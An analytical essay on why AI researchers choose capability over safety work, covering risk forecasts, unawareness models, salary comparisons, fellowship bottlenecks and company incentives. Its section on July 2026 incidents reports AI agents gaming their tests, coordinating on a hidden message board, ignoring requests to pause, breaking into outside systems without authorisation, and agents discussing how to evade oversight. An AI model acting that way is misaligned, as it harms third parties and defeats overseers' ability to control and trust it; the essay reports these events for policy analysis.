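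It is unclear whom to believe. Superforecasters have proved their skill on events within a few years, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. AI experts know the technology better, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they may lack general forecasting skill. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are old by the standards of the field.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 participants, some worried about AI risk and some sceptical, to try to find out why they disagreed (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The worried group gave a 20% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other during the study.

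The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls this agreement one of the study's most thought-provoking results. Many of the sceptics, then, did expect danger from AI, but much later, when later generations of researchers could deal with it. The figures describe only these 22 people, whom the organisers picked because they disagreed.

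*Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year panel the institute has since begun with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In early results, the experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed. The institute had to revise its account of one result because the question had asked panellists to predict one another's answers rather than say what they themselves expected.

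Even small changes in a question's wording can greatly change people's forecasts about AI. In an extreme case, college graduates estimated existential risk from AI to be nearly a million times lower when the question included the odds of other rare events. In Grace and colleagues' survey, participants gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but an even chance of doing so in every occupation only by 2116, although the two achievements are nearly the same.

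Answers about extinction varied less. Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in three ways, and the median answer was 5% or 10% each time. When the question covered any cause involving AI, 47% of participants gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% when it covered only people's inability to control AI. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, but different people answered each version, so the difference may be due to chance.

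These figures don't establish how large the risk is, but even the superforecasters' median, a 0.38% chance of killing eight billion people, amounts to an expected 30 million deaths, which is hardly a reason to ignore the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation because they consider such probabilities too unreliable to inform policy. But if they are right, nobody can use a low estimate to show that AI companies have enough safety researchers.

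How much risk is too much also depends on what people will accept. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of surveyed national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, supported the survey.

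### Do low estimates explain what researchers do?

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present, defining it as research aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving capability. Of 1,329 participants, 70% wanted it prioritised more, up from 49% in 2016. If researchers avoided safety work because they thought the risk exaggerated, most of them should be content with the current amount of safety research. Low estimates of risk therefore cannot by themselves explain why people who want more of it work on something else.

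Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, however, and those who didn't may think differently. If half of the nonrespondents wanted more safety research, the figure for everyone contacted would be 53% instead of 70%, and if fewer than about 46% did, there would be no majority. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this problem by paying participants and revealing little about the subject in advance. They also found that most groups responded at similar rates, and that only about 10% of participants had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI. The survey therefore probably didn't attract mainly activists, but nobody knows the opinions of the other 85%.

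Other answers in the survey favour the overestimation explanation. 55% of participants said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. But participants may have had the general public in mind, and a researcher can believe both that the public fears the wrong things and that safety research deserves more support.

Participants also judged a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Most (54%) called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Someone who holds all these views has a reason to work on something else, even if they don't think the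 risk is small.

People can also say that society should do more without doing anything themselves. Suppose 30 of 1,000 researchers work on safety and 700 want that number doubled. Only 30 people would have to move, so nearly all of the 700 could stay where they are without contradicting themselves. If fewer than 30 moved, low estimates of risk would be an unlikely reason. Pay, fear of damaging a career, a lack of openings, or each person's hope that somebody else will go would be more plausible.

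In Grace and colleagues' survey, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise reports that the experts least familiar with AI safety are the least concerned. Learning about the dangers may have made people more worried, or already worried people may have read more about them.

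## Are researchers unaware of risks nobody has shown them?

According to the unawareness explanation, many AI researchers choose capability work because they are unaware of risks that might change their minds. If that is right, their lack of concern is poor evidence that AI is safe, because they have not judged how serious those risks are, and telling them about the risks might draw more of them into safety work.

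### Unawareness and low probability

Someone who has considered an AI takeover and given it one chance in a thousand has largely dismissed it, and it may take strong evidence to change their mind. A short conversation might be enough to change the mind of someone who has never thought of a takeover, because they haven't assigned it any probability.

Unawareness is hard to measure because asking about a risk brings it to mind. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about human extinction in their 2023 survey, so any respondent who had never considered it when choosing a job had thought of it by the time they answered.

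Specialists know some of the risks that a researcher may be unaware of well, and could explain them in a short conversation. Nobody has thought of the others, and only research or experience will reveal them. These undiscovered risks cannot explain why one researcher works on safety while her colleague works on capability, because neither knows about them. At most, they could lead both to undervalue safety work.

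Economists study unawareness because it affects decisions such as what to write in a contract. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who hires a builder without foreseeing that city rules forbid the driveway he wants. He doesn't know about the rules, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. If he had thought such rules were possible but unlikely, he could have checked or added a contract clause.

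The usual models of choice start with a list of "states", meaning all the ways the world might turn out. An event is a set of states, and a person knows that an event has happened if she has ruled out every state outside it. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model could include someone who is unaware of an event. They set three conditions:

- A person who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that she doesn't know.
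- Nobody can know that she is unaware of a particular event.
- A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

These modest conditions lead to a contradiction. Suppose a researcher is unaware of a hazard. She is then unaware of her own unawareness, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know about it. But nobody can ever know of such unawareness, so the statement "she doesn't know that she is unaware of this hazard" is true in every state. The usual models assume that people know whatever is true in every state. She would therefore have to know the statement and not know it. With U for "is unaware of", K for "knows", ¬ for "not", E for the hazard and Ω for the set of all states, the argument is

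U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

The symbol ⊆ means "lies within" and ∅ is the empty set, so there is no state in which she is unaware of the hazard. Philosophers have since disputed how general this result is, arguing that standard models can represent some other notions of awareness. Still, a calculation that starts from a supposedly complete list of outcomes has no natural way to represent that the list is incomplete.

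In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) consider how beliefs should change when someone discovers a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules out some possibilities and the remaining ones share the probability. In reverse Bayesianism, a newly discovered possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Suppose a company gives a project a 60% chance of succeeding, 30% of running late and 10% of failing. If it discovers a fourth outcome and gives it 10%, the others fall to 54%, 27% and 9%, and success is still twice as likely as delay. The rule doesn't determine whether the new outcome should get 10%, 1% or 40%.

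Karni and Vierø also distinguish discovering a new outcome or action from discovering a new link between familiar ones. A researcher may know that AI models cheat on tests and that hackers break into companies, yet never consider that a test could lead to a break-in.

### How one missing hazard can reverse a choice

Suppose a company knows of three hazards from its AI work. Their expected losses, meaning the probability of each times the damage it would do, are $2 million, $1 million and $1 million. Safety work that would prevent all three costs $6 million, more than the $4 million it would save, so it looks wasteful.

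Suppose there is a fourth hazard that the company hasn't listed, with a 10% chance of causing 50 million dollars of damage. Its expected loss is 5 million, which raises the total to 9 million. If the safety work would prevent this hazard too, it is worth buying, even though the company's original arithmetic was correct.

Reverse Bayesianism changes the figures only slightly. If at most one of these hazards can occur, the new hazard's 10% probability must come from the other outcomes, including the one where nothing goes wrong. The combined expected loss from the three original hazards then falls by a tenth, from 4 million to 3.6 million, and the total with the new hazard is 8.6 million.

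The reversal depends on whether the work protects against a hazard that nobody had in mind when planning it. If f is the fraction of the fourth hazard that the work prevents, the work pays for itself when

4 + 5f > 6, or f > 0.4

A filter against one known kind of misuse would probably fail this test, but monitoring AI systems or restricting what they can access might pass because these measures work against many hazards. Researchers' unawareness of some risks is therefore a better argument for general safeguards, and for research that looks for new hazards, than for safety staff of every kind.

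### What AI researchers know about safety

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, is the most direct attempt to link researchers' concern to the safety ideas they have heard of. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated their familiarity with four concepts from AI safety.

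| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests reliably | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Controlling and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival | 63% | 21% |
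| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Field found that 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and about 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

Researchers can also know about a risk without knowing its name. Although most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. They had evidently met the idea somewhere, or worked it out when they read the question. Researchers in a large field are unfamiliar with many of its terms, including ones unrelated to AI safety. For example, 43% of respondents knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning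 theory.

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect inverse one, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (the square of the correlation). Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI catastrophe and economic growth, goes further and cites Field as showing that experts' disagreement "follows partly from" their differing exposure to safety ideas.

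A correlation cannot establish that reading about risks makes researchers worry, since worry may come before the reading. People who take safety jobs also learn the vocabulary at work, and the few safety researchers in Field's sample might account for nearly the whole correlation. Asked on a five-point scale whether they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and everyone else about 3.3. Suppose safety researchers averaged 3.5 on Field's familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, everyone else averaged 1.1, and scores overall had a standard deviation of 1.3. The gap between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.22 even if familiarity and agreement were unrelated among the other respondents.

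The survey also included an experiment, which was better suited to finding a cause. Field randomly assigned each person one of four passages to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The effect of a few minutes of reading is also weak evidence of what a person might conclude after a month of study.

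In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the alignment problem and the argument about self-preservation, and asked whether the researchers were interested in alignment research. Five to six months later, 51% reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

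This suggests that many researchers had something to learn from the conversation, but Gates had no comparison group of researchers who talked about something else, and people may tell a friendly interviewer that a conversation mattered. Even a lasting effect on someone's beliefs may not affect their choice of job. According to Field, Gates found that researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Some who seem unaware of the arguments may therefore have seen them in a form they found easy to dismiss.

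Knowing about a risk isn't enough to make people change what they do, either. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the chance of catastrophe at about 10% to 25%, yet their companies have kept developing AI. And 77% of Field's respondents already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so for many of them the obstacle must be something other than not knowing that such risks exist.

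### What the July 2026 incidents revealed about foresight

In July 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the break-in led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

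Most of the causes of the incidents were already familiar, which suggests that unawareness did not mislead the companies. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names cheating as a main cause, meaning that agents tried to score well on their tasks by unintended means. OpenAI had published an example a decade earlier, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

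Others had anticipated a loss of control inside an AI company. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises in which participants had to respond to one. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind current models' capabilities. Specialists had also warned that groups of AI agents might coordinate in harmful ways. In February 2026, agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI systems, discussed how to evade oversight.

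The extent of the cooperation at OpenAI was more surprising. The company had meant most of the agents to work alone, but they set up a message board, shared discoveries and divided the work. One outside investigator had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, but the investigators found about 1,200 agents communicating, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The same investigator had assumed that the agents wanted the answers to their tasks, but most of the attackers were trying to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, these agents had misunderstood the scoring and gained nothing.

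Some of this was known to staff but not to the people in charge. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the communication meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Hiring more safety researchers would have helped only if someone had told those leaders what the team saw.

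Anthropic's case fits the unawareness explanation better. The evidence was in the company's own records, but Anthropic found it only in a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. Perhaps nobody at Anthropic had thought to look, or perhaps somebody had but considered a finding too unlikely to be worth the time. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, because the records would have gone unread either way.

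In Karni and Vierø's terms, the companies mostly discovered new links between familiar things. People had already identified cheating, break-ins and cooperation among agents as risks, but it seems nobody had considered that agents cheating on a test could together end up attacking another company.

### Could unknown risks justify any number of staff?

The main objection to arguing from unknown risks is that people can use them to justify any conclusion. The expected loss of 5 million dollars from the fourth hazard was an assumption. Someone who wants a larger safety team could assume 50 million instead, which would make spending 50 million on safety look worthwhile, and an opponent could assume no loss.

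People can count how often new hazards turn up, even though nobody can list the undiscovered ones. In Karni and Vierø's (2014) theory, a decision-maker can't describe unknown consequences but has beliefs about how likely they are to be discovered. In practice, a company could write a dated list of hazards each January, record its serious incidents during the year, and check how many the list had covered.

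Suppose it records 20 incidents and the list missed five of them, or 25%. If the incidents on the list did as much damage on average as the others, the known expected loss of 4 million is three quarters of the total:

4 / 0.75 = 5.3

The safety work costs 6 million, which is still more than it would save. It would pay for itself only if unlisted hazards caused more than a third of all losses. Measuring how often surprises occur can therefore weaken the case for hiring as well as strengthen it.

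Companies could start such a record now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically, according to The Decoder. Statisticians also have ways to use the pattern of what has been found to estimate how many kinds of a thing remain undiscovered.

The record would have to describe risks specifically. A list that included "models may misbehave" would cover every incident, so none would count as a surprise. The break-in at Hugging Face would count as foreseen if the list said "agents cheat on tests", but as a surprise if the list had to mention agents working together against another company. A few years of small incidents also can't reveal much about a catastrophe that might happen once.

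Lists of benefits are incomplete too. Capability research may bring benefits that nobody has imagined, such as a treatment for a disease that doctors think incurable. If the safety work in the example delayed such a benefit, at a cost of another $4 million, its full cost would be $10 million, more than the $9 million it saves.

There may also be safeguards that nobody designed. OpenAI reports that the agents in the July incident sometimes interfered with one another, and that one group delayed another's work while ignoring requests to pause. If such interference halved every loss in the example, the total would fall from 9 million to 4.5 million, and the safety work would again cost more than it saved.

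Unknown benefits and safeguards don't necessarily cancel out unknown risks. Extinction is permanent, while a delayed treatment can still arrive, though too late for some patients, and this difference favours caution about the worst hazards. For repairable damage, a company would need to record pleasant surprises as carefully as unpleasant ones to learn whether its lists lead it to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

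## Do pay, status and the number of posts keep researchers out of safety work?

A researcher who takes the dangers of AI seriously may still choose capability work because it pays better or looks like a surer career (the incentive explanation). She may also apply to a safety team that has no room for her (the hiring-limit explanation).

### What the two kinds of job pay

In 2026 OpenAI advertised similar salaries for safety and capability research, while Anthropic offered some capability engineers far more than some safety researchers. The table pairs posts at the same company that call for similar skills, though no pair matches exactly.

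| Company | Safety post | Salary | Capability post | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science | $350,000–500,000 | RL Engineering | $500,000–850,000 |
| Anthropic | Interpretability | $350,000–850,000 | Pretraining | $350,000–850,000 |
| OpenAI | Misalignment Research | $295,000–445,000 | Agent Post-Training | $295,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Alignment Oversight | $250,000–445,000 | Context, Agent Post-Training | $250,000–380,000 |
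| OpenAI | Agent Safety Training and Evaluations | $380,000–500,000 | Personal AGI | $380,000–500,000 |

The widest gap is in the first row. The pay range in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, RL Engineering* (2025), updated in August 2026, starts where the range in the company's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* ends. (RL is reinforcement learning, and these engineers build the software that trains Claude.) At the midpoints of the two ranges, the RL engineer earns $675,000, 59% more than the alignment researcher's $425,000. The alignment figure dates from March, but pay hadn't obviously changed by the summer, since Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), posted on 30 June, still started at $350,000.

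Part of that gap may reflect experience, since Anthropic looks for at least four years of software engineering in its RL engineers. It also expects their work to help safety researchers as well as capability researchers. The other Anthropic posts don't show lower pay for safety work. *Research Scientist, Interpretability* has the same pay range as *Research Engineer, Pretraining*, a post on the first and largest stage of training. *Research Engineer, Production Model Post-Training*, a job improving the models that Anthropic's customers use, has the same range as Alignment Science.

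OpenAI's most closely matched safety and capability posts are *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Agent Post-Training* (2026), which were posted five days apart with identical salaries. In the next pair, the maximum salary for the safety post, *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026), is $65,000 higher than for *Researcher, Context* (2026). OpenAI's best-paid safety post in the table, on its agent safety team, pays the same as a capability post on what OpenAI calls personal AGI.

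The gap between the top salaries Anthropic advertised for alignment researchers and for pretraining engineers grew from $85,000 in January 2026 to $350,000 later. In January, the company advertised $315,000 to $340,000 for Alignment Science and $340,000 to $425,000 for pretraining. The top of the alignment range then rose by 47%, to $500,000, and the top of the pretraining range doubled, to $850,000. The wider ranges may mean only that the company began to advertise junior and senior posts together. If pay at the top did rise that much, Anthropic was probably competing harder for people who can run large training jobs than for alignment researchers.

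Both companies also offer staff a stake in the company, but their advertisements don't state its value. Two researchers on $425,000 salaries could receive very different equity grants, and at a company whose value is growing as fast as Anthropic's, the difference could exceed their salaries. The advertised salary ranges therefore can't rule out a pay gap at OpenAI or establish the size of the one at Anthropic.

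People outside the companies can give up much more income. A doctoral student in alignment on a $35,000 stipend earns $88,000 a year less than someone in a fairly modest software job paying $123,000, a difference of $440,000 over five years. That may discourage people from training for safety research long before an AI company could hire them.

### Accepting less for work one values

Lower pay for safety work wouldn't necessarily mean that companies undervalue it. In economics, a "compensating differential" is extra pay that makes up for something unpleasant about a job, such as night shifts, or for the lack of something pleasant. The same reasoning implies that employers can pay less for work that people find meaningful, because enough of them will take it anyway.

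Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) examined whether biologists finishing postdoctoral training were offered lower pay by firms that let scientists follow their own research interests and publish. Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, which holds ability constant, because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, making comparisons across firms misleading. Offers that gave a scientist more freedom came with lower pay. An earlier version of the study put the average discount for permission to publish at about 25%.

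Stern distinguished two effects. Scientists may enjoy taking part in science, which lets firms pay them less, but open science may also make a firm's research more productive, and its scientists may then share the gains. In the lecture slides *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) offers economists as an example for students who doubt that anyone would accept lower pay to do research.

If a discount of the same size applied to safety work, a researcher with a capability offer of $600,000 would accept about $450,000 to work on safety. Safety researchers also have more freedom to publish, which should lower their pay further. The OpenAI ranges show no such discount. The first Anthropic pair shows a discount of 37%, but the second shows none. But these figures compare different jobs, and Stern's point was that such comparisons can hide a discount. OpenAI might offer a particular researcher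 less for safety work even though the two posts have the same range.

The discount also varies a lot from person to person. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms that differed only in their rules on publishing. Some wanted a large premium to give up publishing, while others cared little and a few seemed to find publishing a burden. More able scientists wanted a larger premium because they valued publishing more.

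Such differences matter when a company wants to expand a safety team. Suppose 100 researchers could each earn $400,000 a year in capability work. Ten care enough about safety to work on it for $300,000, another 20 would do so for $400,000, and the rest would want more. A team of ten costs $3 million a year. If everyone on the team must earn the same, a team of 30 costs $12 million, or four times as much for three times the people. A company can therefore staff a small safety team cheaply with enthusiasts but attract nobody else at the same salary.

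Sauermann and Roach add that researchers who accept lower pay in order to publish may stay content with it if their aim is to advance science. If they publish to build a reputation, they may soon want a raise or leave for a better offer. Safety researchers who see the work as a way into a famous company could do the same.

### Why fear of catastrophe may not outweigh a salary

Researchers who believe AI could kill them may still turn down safety work because of the pay. One researcher's effect on the danger is small, and nearly all of the benefit goes to other people.

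Economists measure how much people will pay for safety with the "value of a statistical life". If 10,000 people would each pay $650 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, the value is $6.5 million, which is within the usual range. Now take a researcher who thinks her work has a 5% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by five percentage points. To her own survival that is worth

0.05 × 0.05 × $6.5 million = $16,250

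Even this estimate is far too high, because 600 researchers with the same effect would lower the risk by 150 percentage points, which is impossible. If 600 researchers together lowered it by five points, each researcher's share of the reduction would be worth about $540 to her. If she also valued the lives of 150 friends and relatives at a tenth of her own, the total would be 16 times as much, or roughly $8,700, which is still tiny compared with a pay gap of $250,000 a year.

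Someone who gives real weight to the lives of eight billion strangers would choose safety work over a better-paid job, and many people in safety research do reason that way. But most people don't choose jobs that way. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 20% and still take the better-paid job without contradicting herself, so her choice is poor evidence that she thinks the warnings are exaggerated.

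### Credit, computing and later prospects

Good capability work is easy to recognise. A researcher who raises a model's score on a coding test from 40% to 50% can show her manager the result the same day. Preventing an accident produces no such visible result.

A safeguard that halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 10% to 5%, is a considerable achievement. But a year without an accident has a 95% chance with the safeguard and a 90% chance if the safeguard is useless. A manager who starts with even odds that it works should be only 51% confident after one quiet year. After ten quiet years, the figure is

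0.95¹⁰ / (0.95¹⁰ + 0.90¹⁰) = 63%

Few people can wait ten years for a promotion, especially at companies that are little more than ten years old. Meanwhile, a safeguard's drawbacks are visible immediately if it delays a launch or makes the model refuse reasonable requests.

The problem is less severe for safety researchers who look for faults. Anthropic's alignment researchers examine models before release, and a team that catches a model deceiving its users has a visible result. Researchers who defend models against jailbreaks can count how many attacks succeed before and after a change. If promotion depends on visible results, it should favour this work over preventing rare disasters, and may draw safety researchers towards the problems that are easiest to measure.

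Capability work probably offers better access to computing, since safety accounted for about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week the company measured. That access matters to researchers' careers as well as to their research. Anthropic's pretraining engineers, for example, learn to spread a training job over thousands of processors, which is experience few employers can offer.

Companies are more willing to publish safety research than capability research. Published papers help safety researchers prove their ability to future employers, while capability researchers may have little to show outside the company. However, the hiring managers MATS Research interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague, than to publications.

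Colleagues' respect is harder to assess. Respondents to Field's survey broadly supported concern about catastrophic risks, so there is little sign that they look down on safety work, but they could approve of the work without admiring the people who do it. Respect for good intentions also depends on appearances, so researchers can earn it by relabelling capability work as safety work.

A safety specialist has fewer possible employers later in her career because the field is so small. But her skills overlap a great deal with those used in capability work. Anthropic, for example, wants alignment researchers with experience in software, machine learning and reinforcement learning. A researcher who tries safety for two years could probably go back to capability work, although she might have missed two years of experience with the largest training runs.

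### Is safety work bad for a career?

Some researchers may avoid safety work because they think it would endanger their careers. Whether they are right does not depend on whether AI is dangerous. Their concern combines two worries. One is that safety specialists have worse prospects than their colleagues, perhaps because a company cuts their team first when money or computing power is short. The other is that anyone who objects to a product launch will damage their career, whichever team they belong to.

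Researchers could test the first worry by taking people of similar experience who joined safety and capability teams in the same year and comparing their pay, promotions and employment some years later. Counting departures from safety teams isn't enough, because people leave capability teams too, and some leave safety teams in protest or for a better job.

A real difference in job security might matter less than people expect. If a safety researcher had a 15% chance of losing her job within three years and a capability researcher had a 10% chance, and if finding another job took six months, the extra risk would cost someone on $425,000 an average of

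0.05 × $212,500 = $10,625

The loss could be greater if she also forfeited equity. Suppose she wrongly believed her chance of losing the job was 40%. The expected cost would then seem to be $63,750, enough to put some people off. A company could then attract more safety researchers just by publishing what happened to earlier ones. If the risk really were that high, publishing the record would put more people off, and the company would have to offer better job security instead.

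### Many applicants and few places

Pay and prestige would matter less if plenty of people already wanted safety jobs and couldn't get them. Applications to fellowships, which give newcomers a few months of supervised research, suggest that this is the case. Many technical safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and a few receive thousands of applications for each intake. Even so, about 2,000 to 2,500 people should complete one in 2026, more than three times McAleese's count of all technical safety researchers in 2025.

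An acceptance rate of 3% makes the competition look worse than it is, because the same people apply to several programmes. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten fellowships, and each fellowship has 30 places, every fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but 300 of the 1,000 people get a place. Acceptance rates also don't show how many of the rejected applicants would have made good researchers. Some programmes leave places empty despite having many applicants, which suggests that the organisers have doubts about many of those who apply. The organisers may sometimes be wrong, since staff with thousands of forms to read can spend little time on each.

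The job market after the fellowships is more telling. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If the same share of 2,000 graduates wanted to do so in 2026, 1,600 people would be looking for work in the field. At the 21% annual growth that McAleese estimated, a field of 600 technical researchers would add about 126 posts a year. People leaving the field would free some more, and McAleese probably undercounted, but even three times as many openings would leave most of the graduates without one. MATS is also more prestigious than most fellowships, so graduates of other programmes have probably had more trouble finding safety work.

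AI companies can take applications for safety work without having a vacancy. Anthropic asks candidates on its Alignment Science application form which teams interest them, and warns that it won't proceed if none of those teams is hiring. So someone could be well qualified, willing to accept the salary and convinced of the danger, and still not get an interview.

Hiring managers told MATS Research that they lack senior researchers to supervise newcomers, even where they have the money to hire. Each supervisor can guide only a few people before the quality of the work suffers, so organisations choose candidates who need almost no guidance. A three-month fellowship is often too short to identify such candidates, because some fellows do well only under close supervision. Some employers would prefer four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less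 research.

AI may be making the shortage of supervisors worse. MATS Research heard that senior engineers benefit much more from AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept bad code without noticing. Employers expected to need fewer junior staff for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions and check AI's output.

Internal rules on headcount, rather than a lack of supervision, stopped teams at some of the larger organisations from hiring, although they clearly had the capacity to take on more people. MATS Research doesn't identify these organisations, so it's unclear whether they include AI companies. The interviews also covered charities, think tanks and government bodies, whose difficulties may differ from those of a company that can pay $500,000.

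Fellowships also do not always teach the skills that companies want. In one recent analysis, nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required information security skills. Few programmes train people for that side of defensive research, so a surplus of alignment fellows does little to fill those jobs.

### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

Rejected applicants point to too few posts, while empty senior posts point to too few qualified people. Both can exist in one team, because the number of juniors it can take depends on the number of seniors it has. If a company allows a safety team at most H people, and the team has S supervisors who can each guide k juniors, its largest possible size is

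N = min(H, S × (1 + k))

Suppose a team has ten supervisors who can each guide four juniors, which limits it to 50 people. The company would pay for 60 and has advertised five more senior posts, but it hasn't filled any of them, while 400 capable juniors compete for the 40 junior places. There would be too few jobs for juniors even though the manager couldn't find the senior people she needs.

Raising the budget to 100 people would not help, because the team would still lack supervisors. Hiring the five seniors would raise the team's capacity to 75, but the company would cap it at 60 and most of the juniors would still have no post. The same team can therefore lack supervisors one year and approved posts the next. A company's reasons for setting the ceiling at 60 depend on its own interests.

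Hiring only people who need no guidance eases the shortage today but prolongs it, because today's juniors are the most obvious source of future supervisors. If one in ten of the 40 juniors became a supervisor each year, the four new supervisors could guide 16 newcomers between them.

An AI company could also find supervisors in its own capability teams. Many senior people there already know how to run experiments and manage researchers, and a good research manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher. They would have to learn about safety, but that may take less time than turning a new graduate into a manager. If a company says it can't find senior safety staff but pays them no more than its senior capability staff, the shortage is partly a result of what it offers.

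The large number of applicants shows that many people early in their careers want to do safety research and that there are too few places for them. It doesn't show what experienced capability researchers would do if their employer offered them a safety post with the same pay, computing power and chance of promotion.

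## Why might a company hire fewer safety researchers than society would want?

How many safety posts a company opens depends on what it gains from them, which can be far less than what everyone else gains. Suppose a safety team costs $50 million a year and lowers that year's chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of damage by 0.1 percentage points. Its value to society is

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

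which is twice its cost. A company that would bear only a fifth of the damage gains $20 million from the same team, so it doesn't hire. Its managers may have judged the risk correctly. For the company to break even, it would have to bear half the damage, or the team would have to earn it another $30 million, for example by improving its products.

### Who pays for an accident

If the company in the example has $20 billion, it can't pay out more than that, however large the accident. For an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, the team's value to society rises to $1 billion, while its value to the company stays at $20 million. The threat of lawsuits is therefore less effective for the worst accidents, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

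Trout asks whether AI companies could pay a $20 billion claim, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but such a claim might have bankrupted Anthropic or OpenAI. That judgement is based on finances from 2025 or earlier, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic's value has since grown many times over, so such a claim is now less likely to bankrupt it. Trout also doubts that ability to pay is the most important factor, and expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would run their companies much the same way even if they had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

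Trout gives more weight to competition and to spillovers, the benefits of research that go to rivals. A new way to detect deception in a model may cost a great deal to discover and little to copy. Suppose five companies would each bear a fifth of the damage in the example. Together they would gain the full $100 million and could share the team for $10 million each, but each would prefer the other four to pay. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, may also discourage joint safety work even where it would clearly help. Anthropic and OpenAI still ran a joint pilot evaluation of alignment in 2025.

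Capability research has spillovers too. If a model helps find a new medicine, patients may gain much more than the company that trained the model. Companies may therefore do too little of both kinds of research, so the first example doesn't prove that safety's share is too small. That would be true only if companies captured less of the value of safety research than of capability research. This is plausible for rare disasters, because customers pay for a more capable model every month but can't see that a disaster has become less likely. It is less plausible for everyday faults.

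### A race between rivals

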